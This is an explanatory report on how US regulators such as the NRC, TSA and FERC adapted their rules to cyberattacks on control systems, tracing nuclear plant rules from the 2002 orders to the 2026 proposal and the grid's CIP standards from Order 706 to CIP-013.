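# How safety regulators adapt when a new kind of attack outruns their rules

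## Rules, guidance and orders: how a safety regulator closes a gap

A safety regulator is a public body that a legislature has made responsible for keeping the risks of a hazardous activity tolerable. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for reactors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for road vehicles and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is responsible for the security of airports, railways and pipelines.

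Regulators wrote most of their safety rules before anyone attacked control systems, which are the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers of nuclear plants gave computer security little thought because the equipment had fixed wiring, separate parts and no link to outside networks. Digital equipment removed much of that protection because staff can reprogram it and it shares connections.

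An attack class is a family of attacks that work by the same means, such as intrusion over a network. In prompt injection, a more recent class, text placed in the input of a language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text) makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. When an attack class is new, existing rules usually contain no provision written for it. The regulator's response then depends on its powers and how quickly it can use them.

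### What a regulator may do

The NRC has unusually wide powers. According to its *How We Regulate*, it writes regulations and guidance, licenses companies to run reactors, certifies equipment such as the casks that carry spent fuel, inspects sites, and investigates and punishes violations. The legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its *Enforcement Statutory Authority and Regulations* lists the main tools under that act: inspections, orders, licence revocations, and fines that can be charged for each day of a violation.

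Regulators of mass-produced goods rely more on recalls. NHTSA and the FDA can require a manufacturer to repair or withdraw products it has already sold. Regulators also get involved at different stages. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the FAA, which generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, with NHTSA, which more often arrives near the end. An agency that must approve a design can withhold approval until the maker has answered questions about a new attack, while an agency that arrives late may have to deal with the same weakness in vehicles already on the road.

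However, a regulator can impose a fine only when someone has broken a requirement. If no binding rule covers a class of attack, inspectors may see the weakness but have no rule to cite. Recall is a partial exception, since a regulator can treat a weakness as a defect without a rule about it. The ways a regulator can make requirements therefore matter at least as much as the sanctions for breaking them.

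### From advisory to statute

The quickest tool is the advisory. The NRC's *Generic Communications Program* covers several kinds, from information notices, which describe what went wrong at some plant, to bulletins, which make urgent requests and usually require a reply. None can impose a new requirement, so the NRC has to issue an order to do that. A bulletin still has some effect, because a company will find it awkward to state in writing that it has done nothing about a problem.

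Guidance takes longer, since it contains worked-out advice on how to comply. It has no legal force of its own, but NEI (2000), the US nuclear industry's trade association, explained that a plant owner may adopt a particular provision of a regulatory guide as a controlling value in the plant's design, such as a requirement that charcoal filters be 99% efficient. Engineers and companies can also agree on a standard or guidance document themselves, which the regulator then endorses as an acceptable way to comply. The NRC announces some of these endorsements in its *Regulatory Issue Summaries*. The National Academies found that standards are generally easier to update than regulations. Neither process is fast, especially when several countries have to agree.

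Emergency orders are both quick and binding, so a regulator that uses them does not have to trade speed for force. TSA has used them heavily. If its administrator determines that transport security needs a directive immediately, TSA must by law issue it without notice or public comment. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from other departments ratifies it, in which case it can last a year. In October 2022 TSA issued a directive requiring certain railways to protect their computers from attack, and it has issued updated versions every year since.

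CN, a freight railway, challenged this in court, arguing that an emergency is something sudden, like a fire or a flood, and that a threat which never goes away doesn't qualify. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 2025, in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The judges pointed to national emergencies that had lasted for decades and to the fresh intelligence TSA had used for each new version of the directives. They also held that TSA did not have to weigh costs against benefits before issuing a directive. But they said directives are "probably not the appropriate mechanism to permanently institute elaborate compliance programs".

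Airports had a similar experience. TSA proposed cybersecurity requirements for large airports in August 2022, received hundreds of comments, withdrew the proposal in November, and issued much the same text as an emergency amendment in March 2023. Airports had 30 days to list their critical systems and 90 to submit a plan. Another appeals court upheld the amendment in January 2026, in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*. According to a DHS notice, *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation*, the amendment did not need the oversight board's approval to stay in force because TSA had acted under a different regulation. The court did not decide that point because the airport had raised it too late. TSA's emergency power over computer security is therefore considerably wider than its name suggests, but both rulings rest on statutes specific to TSA, so other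 regulators cannot simply rely on them.

Regulations and statutes are the slowest instruments and the hardest to undo. A statute can give an agency a power it lacks, which the agency cannot do for itself. A statute can also order an agency to write a regulation, but the agency's work on that regulation starts only after the statute passes.

### How an agency writes a regulation

The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the default procedure in the United States, notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency first needs authority from Congress. It then drafts a proposal and, if the rule counts as significant, sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks it against the President's policies and circulates it to other departments. For an economically significant rule, the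 agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. It then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice states the agency's legal authority and the terms or subject of the rule.

Anyone may now comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, changes the text where it sees reason to, and sends the rule back to OIRA if it is significant. It then publishes the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the comments. The rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later.

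Those two waiting periods can add up to as little as two months. Most of the time spent on a rule goes into drafting, cost analysis, review and answering objections, and agency staff do this work knowing that a court may strike the rule down if they acted arbitrarily or exceeded their authority. Congress can also overturn a finished rule by joint resolution, or forbid the agency to spend money on it. President Trump's "ten-for-one" policy also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one. An agency can avoid the procedure by issuing guidance instead, and it may go straight to a final rule where comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

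In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and both the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must adopt it. Product laws usually set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised European standards. UN vehicle regulations are common technical texts that governments vote on at a forum in Geneva. The countries that apply a regulation approve new vehicle types against it and accept each other's approvals.

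### Performance-based and prescriptive rules

Regulators have to decide how much detail to put in a rule, guidance document or order. A prescriptive rule states the measures a company must take, while a performance-based rule states the required result and lets the company choose the method. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper that set the agency's definitions, illustrates the difference with the inspection of a pump. Under a prescriptive rule, the inspector might check that the maintenance technician has had the required training, whereas under a performance-based rule, the inspector checks that the pump works.

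The white paper limits the performance-based approach to cases where there is something to measure or calculate, an objective criterion to measure it against, and enough margin that missing the criterion does not itself create an immediate danger. A pump can meet these conditions, but resistance to attack fits them badly, because nobody can test defences against the real attacker, and a year without incidents may mean either that the defences are good or that no one tried. Prescriptive rules avoid the measurement problem, but they tie companies to the protections that seemed right when officials wrote the rules, which is a weakness when the attacks keep changing.

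The National Academies found that officials use the term "performance-based" both for rules that mandate outcomes and for rules that require a company to run a management system, with its own plans for finding and reducing risks. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) objects to this usage because a management rule demands no particular outcome. A company complies by planning, and can still have an accident. Such rules suit complicated risks that differ from site to site, if the regulator has staff who can judge the plans and the companies have staff who can write them. TSA's railway directives are partly of this type. They require each railway to draw up an implementation plan, but they also name measures the plan must contain, including network separation, continuous monitoring and timely software updates.

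### Why rules for equipment failure miss deliberate attack

Safety engineers ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. For ordinary equipment, test results and operating records help them estimate the likelihood. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. If two such pumps fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so adding the second pump makes it 1,000 times less likely that no pump starts.

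Regulators built this reasoning into their rules. Criterion 17 in *10 CFR 50 App A*, the NRC's design criteria for reactors, requires on-site power supplies with enough independence and redundancy to do their safety work "assuming a single failure". That is a sensible demand for faults such as worn bearings and flat batteries. But if both pumps take commands from the same software, an intruder who can stop one can probably stop the other. The chance of losing both is then roughly the chance that the intruder gets in, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. The IAEA warns that a cyberattack could affect several channels of a reactor's protection system at once, or both the protection system and the ordinary controls it backs up, and so put the plant into a condition that its safety analysis does not cover.

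Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, made the general point that analysts assume unlikely events happen independently or at random, but an attacker may be able to cause any combination of them on purpose. The attacker can also wait to strike until, for example, the backup generator is out for repair.

Researchers disagree about whether analysts can repair the method by estimating the probability of attack. Ezell and colleagues had argued that such an estimate is not fundamentally different from one for a natural hazard or a machine. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers learn, and may even use the defender's own estimates to pick a target. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded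 against an undefended target. An analyst using the conventional method would predict plan B and put the whole defence budget there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he switches to A in the 40% of cases where it will not. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The numbers are artificial, and Brown and Cox concede that the conventional answer holds where the attacker can learn little beforehand. But intruders in a computer network can often spend months looking around before they act, so they are closer to the case where the conventional answer fails.

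Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) note in *Security-Informed Safety* that safety standards already told engineers to consider malevolent acts when analysing hazards. In their view, the hazards stay the same but the judgement of likelihood has to change. They add that protection weakens as attackers gain skill and better tools, even when the equipment has not changed. A regulator that approved a control system ten years ago may have a sound record of how its parts wear out but a badly outdated picture of who can break into it. An agency that cannot say how often attacks will come also has no firm figure for a new rule's benefits, which it must set against the costs.

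### Measuring the delay

Five dates let us compare how quickly regulators responded to an attack class: its public demonstration, the first official guidance, the first binding rule, the deadline for full compliance, and the first enforcement. A delay is the time between two of these dates, and it means little unless both are named. In an invented example, researchers publicly show that they can take over a passenger lift's control system through its maintenance connection, and the lift regulator responds as follows.

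| Date | Invented lift case |
|---|---|
| Public demonstration | March 2010 |
| First official guidance | March 2012 |
| First binding rule | September 2015 |
| Full compliance due | September 2018 |
| First enforcement | March 2020 |

The length of the delay depends on which events are counted. Guidance came two years after the demonstration and the first enforcement came ten years after it, so the regulator's press office could truthfully report a delay of two years and a critic a delay of ten. Rulemaking took three and a half years once officials had recognised the problem, counting from the guidance to the binding rule. For passengers, the most useful figure is probably the eight and a half years from demonstration to full compliance, because until then some owners could lawfully leave their lifts open to the attack.

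Choosing an end point is harder with real cases because regulators' responses end in different kinds of action. An order grounding an aircraft type can remove the danger within hours, but the aircraft still need to be repaired. A statute may take years to pass and then only instruct an agency to begin writing a rule. A guidance document may appear quickly, but nobody is obliged to follow it. Ranking regulators by how soon each reached one of these end points would compare actions with different effects. Even a single agency can look fast or slow on the same problem, depending on the end point. TSA had a binding order on railway computer security in force in October 2022, but it did not propose the ordinary regulation meant to replace that order until November 2024, and it had not issued a final version when the court ruled against CN in August 2025.

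## Nuclear power plants in the United States

The NRC imposed its first binding requirement for computers at nuclear plants in February 2002. Plants did not have to comply in full with the permanent rule until 2017. In the almost sixteen years between, the agency and the industry turned a short emergency instruction into a programme that engineers could carry out and inspectors could check.

### The orders of 2002 and 2003

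The attacks of September 11, 2001, which did not target computers, led the NRC to review its security requirements for reactors and other nuclear sites. According to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, the NRC then ordered plants on February 25, 2002 to address certain cyber threats. On April 29, 2003, it added to the kinds of cyberattack they had to resist by issuing an order that revised the design basis threat, its description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The NRC kept the detailed requirements secret.

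In a Federal Register (2015) notice, the NRC explained why the attacks with hijacked aircraft were a reason to regulate computers. The attacks had shown that an enemy could strike several kinds of infrastructure at once, and a cyberattack would let someone strike many reactors at once from a distance.

Between the two orders, on January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It came through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall, spread from the business network to the plant network, and infected a server that lacked a fix Microsoft had issued six months earlier. For nearly five hours, the worm's traffic disabled the display that shows operators the reactor's most important safety readings. It also disabled another plant computer for about six hours. The reactor was already idle for repairs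 and the analogue backups kept working, so the public was in no danger. Seven months later, the NRC described the incident to other plants in an information notice.

Slammer was not aimed at Davis-Besse, which made the incident more worrying in one respect, because a plant could lose safety displays to an attacker who had never heard of it. The NRC's account of the origins of its computer rules nevertheless starts with September 11, not Davis-Besse. The worm better marks when this class of attack was publicly demonstrated at a nuclear plant, but the agency had issued a binding order eleven months earlier.

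### From a voluntary programme to a binding rule

The industry wrote the first general programme, a Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) document called NEI 04-04. The NRC accepted it in late 2005, and plants adopted it voluntarily over the next few years, which gave them a common starting point.

On October 26, 2006, the NRC proposed adding computer security to its regulations, as one paragraph in a much larger rule about guards, fences and access. The final rule of March 27, 2009 moved computer security to its own section, 10 CFR 73.54. The NRC explained that computer security needs technical knowledge that a plant's security staff may not have, and that a separate section would be easier to extend to other kinds of nuclear site later. In March 2007, the NRC had also added cyberattack to the design basis threat by regulation.

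Detailed guidance came after the rule. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.71 (RG 5.71) in January 2010, and the industry issued its equivalent, NEI 08-09, later that year, according to *Cybersecurity*, the NRC's public summary of its work. A plant may follow either.

The NRC let plants comply in eight steps, or milestones. The first seven, due by the end of 2012, covered the most urgent work, such as identifying the important equipment, cutting it off from outside networks and controlling the laptops and memory sticks that staff connect to it. The eighth was to put the complete programme in place, which most plants had until 2017 to do.

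| Step | Date | Time since the previous step | Time since September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | February 2002 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Slammer at Davis-Besse | January 2003 | 11 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Second order | April 2003 | 3 months | 1 year 7 months |
| NRC accepts industry programme | Late 2005 | About 2½ years | About 4 years |
| Proposed rule | October 2006 | Under a year | 5 years 1 month |
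| Final rule | March 2009 | 2 years 5 months | 7 years 6 months |
| NRC guide | January 2010 | 10 months | 8 years 4 months |
| First inspections under the rule | 2013 | About 3 years | About 12 years |
| Full compliance due at most plants | 2017 | About 4 years | About 16 years |
| Last of the phased inspections | 2021 | About 4 years | About 20 years |

The NRC took 29 months to turn its proposal into a final rule, but plants then had more than eight years to comply in full. They spent much of that time working out which of their devices the rule covered.

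### How the rule works

Section 73.54 requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are adequately protected against cyberattacks, up to and including the design basis threat. It covers the systems behind these functions:

- safety, including equipment that is only "important to safety";
- security, such as alarms and access control;
- emergency preparedness, including communication with people off the site;
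- support, meaning equipment such as power or cooling whose loss would harm any of the others.

The rule lists the kinds of harm a plant must prevent: damage to the integrity or confidentiality of data and software, loss of access to systems, and interference with how equipment runs. It does not list methods of attack, so it may also apply to newer ones such as prompt injection.

To find out what it must protect, a plant first lists the digital systems that serve these functions. Its staff then check each device in those systems. If an attack on the device could harm the system's function, the device is a critical digital asset. This can be true even of a device that could never cause an accident by itself, because an intruder may be able to use it to reach something that could.

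A handheld tool that technicians use to calibrate pressure sensors doesn't control anything in the plant, but it would be a critical digital asset if malicious software on it could make the sensors in a reactor's protection system read low. A similar tool that technicians use only on the visitor centre's heating would not qualify. The NRC says that such decisions need an analysis of the particular site, so neither the rule nor RG 5.71 contains a list of devices.

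In October 2010 the commissioners decided that the rule also covers the balance of plant, which is the turbine, the generator and other equipment outside the nuclear part of the station. Staff took this to mean equipment that could directly or indirectly affect the reactor's chain reaction. After the decision, the separate security standards for the power grid no longer applied to that equipment.

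Once a plant has listed its critical digital assets, it has to check each one against a catalogue of security controls in the guidance. Some controls are technical, such as passwords and activity logs, and others concern how people work, such as rules for bringing in a memory stick. Staff must apply each control, or else record why an alternative is as good or why the control is unnecessary. The plant must also build several layers of defence, so that one failure does not let an intruder through. According to the NRC, operating plants have isolated the computers that monitor and control safety systems from outside communications, including the internet. Plants commonly do this with hardware that lets data out but physically cannot let any in.

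For as long as the plant runs, the company must also train its staff, assess changes to equipment before making them, maintain its ability to detect and recover from attacks, and review the programme at least every two years. It sets all this out in a cybersecurity plan, which it submits to the NRC for approval. Any controls it copies from RG 5.71 or NEI 08-09 into the approved plan become binding.

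If a plant had 1,000 critical digital assets and 100 controls could apply to each, to use hypothetical figures, its staff would have to make and record 100,000 decisions. Each device they could leave off the list would spare them 100 decisions, which helps to explain why the industry cared so much about the rule's scope.

### Inspections without fines

The NRC began inspecting the programmes in 2013, about four years after it issued the rule. By 2016 it had inspected every plant once. It completed the final phase of the implementation inspections in 2021, and in 2022 it added cybersecurity to its routine inspections of all reactors.

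NEI reported that by March 2014 inspectors had found several violations of low safety significance, in which plants had failed to recognise devices that needed protection. In its reply, the NRC confirmed that there had been violations but said it had not cited plants that had made a "good faith" effort to meet the first seven milestones. It wanted companies to correct their mistakes before the full programme was due.

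The regulator seems to have issued no fines in these years. Enforcement therefore began in 2013 or early 2014 if an inspector's finding counts, but it has no clear start date if enforcement requires a penalty. The leniency was probably sensible while everyone was still learning what the rule required, but it makes the absence of fines poor evidence of how well plants were protected at the time.

### The dispute over scope and cost

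On June 12, 2014, NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule to the digital equipment needed to prevent damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, plus any equipment whose failure would cause a scram (an emergency shutdown of the reactor). NEI said plants were spending time and money on hundreds or thousands of devices that had nothing to do with radiological sabotage, including fax machines, pagers, radios and certain calculators.

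NEI also objected on legal grounds that the public had never had a chance to comment on the wording that defined the rule's scope, because the NRC had added it after the 2006 proposal. NEI argued that the resulting scope was broader than the commissioners had intended and inconsistent with the rules for guards and fences, which aim to prevent core damage and sabotage of spent fuel.

Companies that supported the petition added complaints from their own plants. One said inspectors treated backup valve indicators as critical, which added hundreds of components to its programme. It said losing an indicator might delay operators but would not make the plant unsafe. Others argued that compliance competed directly for money with modifications that would make plants safer. Two commenters said the NRC had badly underestimated the cost of the rule.

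Of the 19 comments, 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. The opponents argued that attacks on equipment outside NEI's narrower scope could still contribute to a core melt, and that a plant whose emergency communications were down could not notify emergency responders as the regulations require. One of them wanted stronger rules, pointing out that isolation from outside networks does not stop a well-meaning employee from plugging in an infected memory stick.

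The commissioners approved the refusal on July 9, 2021 (Held, 2021, *Staff Requirements*), and the NRC published it on August 10, after the industry had waited more than seven years for an answer. On the legal point, the NRC replied that the 2006 text had already covered computers whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the final wording only spelled this out. On scope, it said it had deliberately included equipment that could lead to sabotage indirectly, because attackers could use a less important device to reach a more important one. It had included emergency systems because they limit the harm if an attack succeeds. The NRC therefore concluded that granting the petition would increase the risk.

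The agency admitted that its 2009 analysis had underestimated costs, because plants had identified far more critical digital assets than it had expected. It blamed this on companies being over-cautious in drawing up their lists, not on the wording of the rule. Its remedy was better guidance. NEI 13-10, an NEI guidance document, already let plants sort devices by the consequences of an attack and apply fewer controls to the less important ones, and further revisions were under way.

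The NRC had the stronger argument about scope. At Davis-Besse, an attack reached a safety display through a connection that nobody thought important. The NRC's account of the costs is less convincing. Inspectors recorded violations when a plant left a device off its list, but listing too many only cost the plant money, so the agency's enforcement naturally led plants to be overcautious. The revised guidance sorted devices by how serious the consequences of an attack on them would be, which gave the industry part of what it had asked for without requiring the NRC to change the regulation.

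### A reporting rule that nobody used

The 2009 rule did not require plants to tell the NRC about cyberattacks. Staff had moved the reporting provisions into a separate proposal, mostly about the weapons that guards may carry, which the agency published in February 2011. That proposal stalled over guidelines for firearms background checks, and in December 2013 staff decided to finish the cyberattack reporting provisions separately. The NRC published the final rule, 10 CFR 73.77, on November 2, 2015, and plants had to comply by May 2, 2016.

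Until then, plants had reported voluntarily. According to the Federal Register notice, these reports had provided some useful information, including cases in which a supplier's software update contained malicious code. But voluntary reports could come late or not at all. The new rule set deadlines of one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, so that the NRC could warn other plants and government agencies while an attack was still spreading. NEI asked the agency to delay the requirement until each plant's security plan took effect. The NRC refused because some of those plans would not be fully effective for several years.

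Ten years later, the NRC (2026) stated in a proposal to change its security rules that no licensee had ever made a notification under section 73.77. Licensees had instead used the older reporting rules for safety and security events.

If those older rules brought in the same information just as quickly, section 73.77 was a duplicate. But without a count of the computer incidents that companies reported under those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether plants had many incidents or hardly any. A decade without reports also does not show that the one-hour deadline was useless, because the agency wrote it for a rare event, an attack on many plants at once, that does not appear to have happened.

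### The 2026 security proposal

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. On reactor security, he asked the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

The first change to cybersecurity oversight came in April 2026, when the commissioners approved an overhaul of security inspections that did not need a new regulation. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that cybersecurity inspections would take place every three years instead of every two. Across all security subjects, average routine inspection time per plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48%.

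The 253-page proposed rule followed in June. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* called it an "omnibus" because it also covers matters unrelated to computers, such as random drug tests for employees. Its main cybersecurity changes are as follows.

| Subject | At present | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in RG 5.71 | Full catalogue | About 19% fewer, with credit for good practices a plant already uses |
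| Incident reports | Separate rule, 73.77 | General rules for safety and security events |
| New reactors under the older licensing routes (parts 50 and 52) | Must follow 73.54 | May choose 73.54 or 73.110 |

Section 73.110 comes from part 53, a licensing route the NRC completed in March 2026 for new kinds of reactor. Under 73.54, operators start from a plant's functions and identify the devices that could affect them. Section 73.110 puts more weight on consequences, so a reactor that could do little harm even after a successful attack needs less protection. The agency says this suits a wider range of designs. The approach is close to the principle behind NEI's petition, that protection should depend on how much radiological harm an attack could do, but the NRC is offering it only to new applicants.

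The NRC says the shorter guide would focus on safety and security rather than "general cybersecurity hygiene", and would draw on what plants have learned from using the existing guide. It estimates that the whole rule would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of the savings going to the industry. The estimate covers drug testing, guards and everything else in the proposal, so it does not show how much the cybersecurity changes would save.

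In a press release, the NRC (2026) presented the proposal as a move from decades-old prescriptive rules to performance-based ones. Chairman Ho Nieh said it would modernise regulation by "focusing on credible risks, enabling innovation and eliminating unnecessary burden". This argument fits the rules on guards and fences better than the computer security rule, Section 73.54, which dates from 2009 and which the proposal describes as already performance-based.

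Opponents of the petition warned that narrower requirements would roll back protection that nuclear safety depends on, and that only strong, layered defences would discourage attackers from exploring a plant's systems. The NRC agreed in 2021. The same objection applies to removing "hygiene" controls in 2026, since hygiene usually means routine measures such as installing software fixes and tracking outside connections, and those measures failed at Davis-Besse.

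However, the changes are milder than those the petition requested. The scope of section 73.54 would stay the same, and operating plants would still have to maintain their programmes. A plant whose plan follows NEI 08-09 would gain nothing directly from a shorter RG 5.71. Removing controls that duplicate others would spare plants some paperwork, but removing those that protect minor devices through which an intruder might enter would give up part of what the NRC defended in 2021. Near misses could also go unreported under the new arrangement unless the general rules, like section 73.77, cover events that could have harmed a plant as well as those that did.

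The rule is not yet final. In February 2026 the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) set publication for November 23, the executive order's deadline. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials still expected to meet it. By September the date had slipped to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the agency's website. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations under the order came in October, but it concerned the use of test data from government reactor projects.

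Even with the delay, the NRC would take less than seven months to get from proposal to final rule. The original cybersecurity rule took 29 months, and the reporting rule took 57. The public had about a month to comment this time, compared with 180 days on the proposal that first contained the reporting rule.

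## The North American power grid

Electricity companies write the computer security standards for the North American grid, vote on them and then have to obey them. A federal commission can approve the standards, send them back or order new ones, but it cannot write them. In January 2008 the commission issued an order that approved the first eight standards and listed their faults. Utilities did not have to follow a version that dealt with those faults until July 2016.

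### How the industry makes a standard

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, after a blackout in 1965, and they followed its policies voluntarily for four decades. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave it authority to oversee the reliability of the bulk power system, meaning the larger power plants and the high-voltage lines that connect them. In 2006, FERC certified NERC to draft and enforce reliability standards. The act does not cover the local lines that carry power to homes, which the states regulate. Canadian provinces decide for themselves whether to adopt NERC's standards.

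The standards on security are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and each has a number. CIP-013, which deals with risks from suppliers, went through the usual steps:

1. In July 2016 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on the subject within a year. This was Order 829. It set out the objectives and left the wording to NERC.
2. A drafting team, made up mostly of people from utilities, wrote a text and asked the industry for comments.
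3. Companies registered with NERC voted. NERC divides voters into segments, such as transmission owners and large customers, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. Voters rejected the first draft in early 2017 and approved a revised one that summer.
4. NERC's board adopted the standard, and NERC filed it with FERC in September 2017.
5. FERC invited public comment, then approved the standard in October 2018 in Order 850, which also told NERC to widen it.
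6. Utilities had to comply from October 1, 2020, three months later than planned because of the pandemic.
7. Six regional bodies now audit compliance. They and NERC propose penalties, which FERC can review.

FERC cannot issue a security directive overnight, as TSA can. Congress created an emergency power for the grid in 2015 but gave it to the Secretary of Energy, who can use it only after the President has declared a grid security emergency.

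### From the 2003 blackout to Order 706

Patrick Miller, one of the first CIP auditors, traces the standards to a plan to redesign electricity markets in *How it started, where it's going*, a discussion with former NERC manager Earl Shockley. FERC circulated the plan, which had a security appendix of about 14 pages, around the time of the September 11 attacks. The market plan failed, but the industry kept working on the security part, and in August 2003 NERC adopted a temporary standard, Urgent Action 1200. Miller's managers at the utility where he then worked told him that NERC's rules had always been voluntary and would stay that way.

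On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after a line touched a tree and a software bug silenced the alarms that should have alerted operators. The blackout was an accident, but it persuaded Congress that voluntary reliability rules were not enough. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards mandatory, including those for computer security.

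NERC filed eight CIP standards with FERC in August 2006. In March 2007, while FERC was still considering them, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory ran a test called Aurora. They sent remote commands to a device that engineers had installed to protect a diesel generator. The commands made the device disconnect the generator from the grid and reconnect it a moment later, when the two had fallen out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the generator's shaft back into step, and after several of these shocks the generator was shaking, smoking and ruined.

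CNN broadcast a video of the test that September. On October 17, 2007, a House subcommittee held a hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009). James Langevin, the chairman, said officials had told him the same method would work on larger generators, and that he had reason to believe utilities had not fully carried out the protective measures the government had developed. He and two colleagues had already told FERC that NERC's proposed standards were too narrow. The standards aimed to keep the bulk system as a whole running, and Langevin thought they ignored how losing power in one region could affect hospitals, refineries or military bases. He also said they would leave out many generating units and the telecommunications equipment that utilities rely on.

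FERC approved the eight standards anyway on January 18, 2008, in Order 706, and directed NERC to make substantial changes. One was to remove wording that let a company apply the standards according to its "reasonable business judgment". Another was to have someone outside the company review its list of critical assets.

The industry took almost four and a half years to move from a voluntary rule, the temporary standard of August 2003, to a binding one under Order 706. The first utilities did not have to show auditors full compliance until 2010. Order 706 came only four months after the Aurora broadcast, which would make it the fastest response in the nuclear or electricity record, but that interval is misleading because NERC had written the standards before the Aurora test took place.

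### Utilities that declared nothing critical

The first standard in the series, CIP-002, determined how much of the rest applied to each utility. A utility devised its own method of assessing risk and used it to list its critical assets, such as power plants, substations and control centres. It then listed the computers those assets depended on. If either list was empty, the utility had almost nothing more to do under the standards.

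In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of the companies that answered had identified at least one critical asset, and only 23% had identified a critical computer. Among companies that own or operate power plants, 29% reported a critical asset.

Some of them were surely right, because many registered companies are small. But Assante asked them to look again. He pointed out that engineers were used to considering the failure of one plant or substation, whereas an intruder might reach many at once through shared systems. Utilities also had an incentive to list too few assets, since leaving one out saved money and they could defend the choice with a method they had designed. Nuclear plants had the opposite incentive and listed too many devices for fear of violations.

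NERC's second and third versions of the standards, which FERC approved in 2009 and 2010, met some of the demands in Order 706 but kept this method. Version 4 replaced it with 17 fixed criteria. For example, a plant counted as critical if its units could together produce at least 1,500 megawatts, and transmission equipment counted if it ran at 500 kilovolts or higher. FERC found in its *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) that companies' own methods generally did not identify critical assets adequately. It expected the number of control centres listed as critical to rise from 425 to 553, or from about 57% to 74% of all control centres.

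Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, objected that voltage and megawatts are poor measures of how much the grid depends on a particular plant. NV Energy, from Nevada, said the criteria would cover facilities whose protection added little. FERC was more worried that Version 4 still protected too little. It gave NERC until March 31, 2013, to deliver standards that fully met Order 706, and it required NERC to report its progress every quarter.

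NERC filed Version 5 two months before the deadline. FERC approved it in November 2013 and let utilities skip Version 4, which never took effect. Version 5 puts every computer system that could affect the bulk power system within 15 minutes into one of three classes:

- high impact, mainly the largest control centres;
- medium impact, including systems at the biggest power plants and the most important substations;
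- low impact, which is everything else.

Companies can no longer declare that the standards do not apply to their part of the bulk system, but the duties differ greatly between impact classes. Low-impact systems need only a basic security plan, and utilities have until July 2029 to meet new requirements for detecting malicious traffic and checking the identity of remote users on these systems.

Fixed thresholds are easy to audit but possible to design around. Suppose a plant has two units of 800 megawatts each. If one computer system can stop both, it controls 1,600 megawatts, which is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact. If each unit has its own system, both systems are low impact. Separation is useful protection, but less so if the two systems share a software flaw. A similar problem arises when many small generators share a control room. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*,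 from Miller's consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that FERC's auditors flagged both shared control centres that companies had rated low impact and AI tools' access to protected information.

### Attacks through suppliers

Version 5 required utilities to protect their own systems but included little about their suppliers. In June 2014 security firms reported that attackers had planted a program called Havex in software that several makers of industrial control equipment offered on their websites. Customers who downloaded the software infected their own computers. FERC proposed a supplier standard in July 2015 and ordered one a year later.

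CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing risk when it buys equipment and services. The plan must cover several topics, including how suppliers will report security incidents, how the utility will check that software is genuine, and how it will control suppliers' remote access. The standard places no duties on suppliers, over whom FERC has no authority, and it does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts. It also left out low-impact systems and, until 2022, the systems that control electronic access to higher-impact ones.

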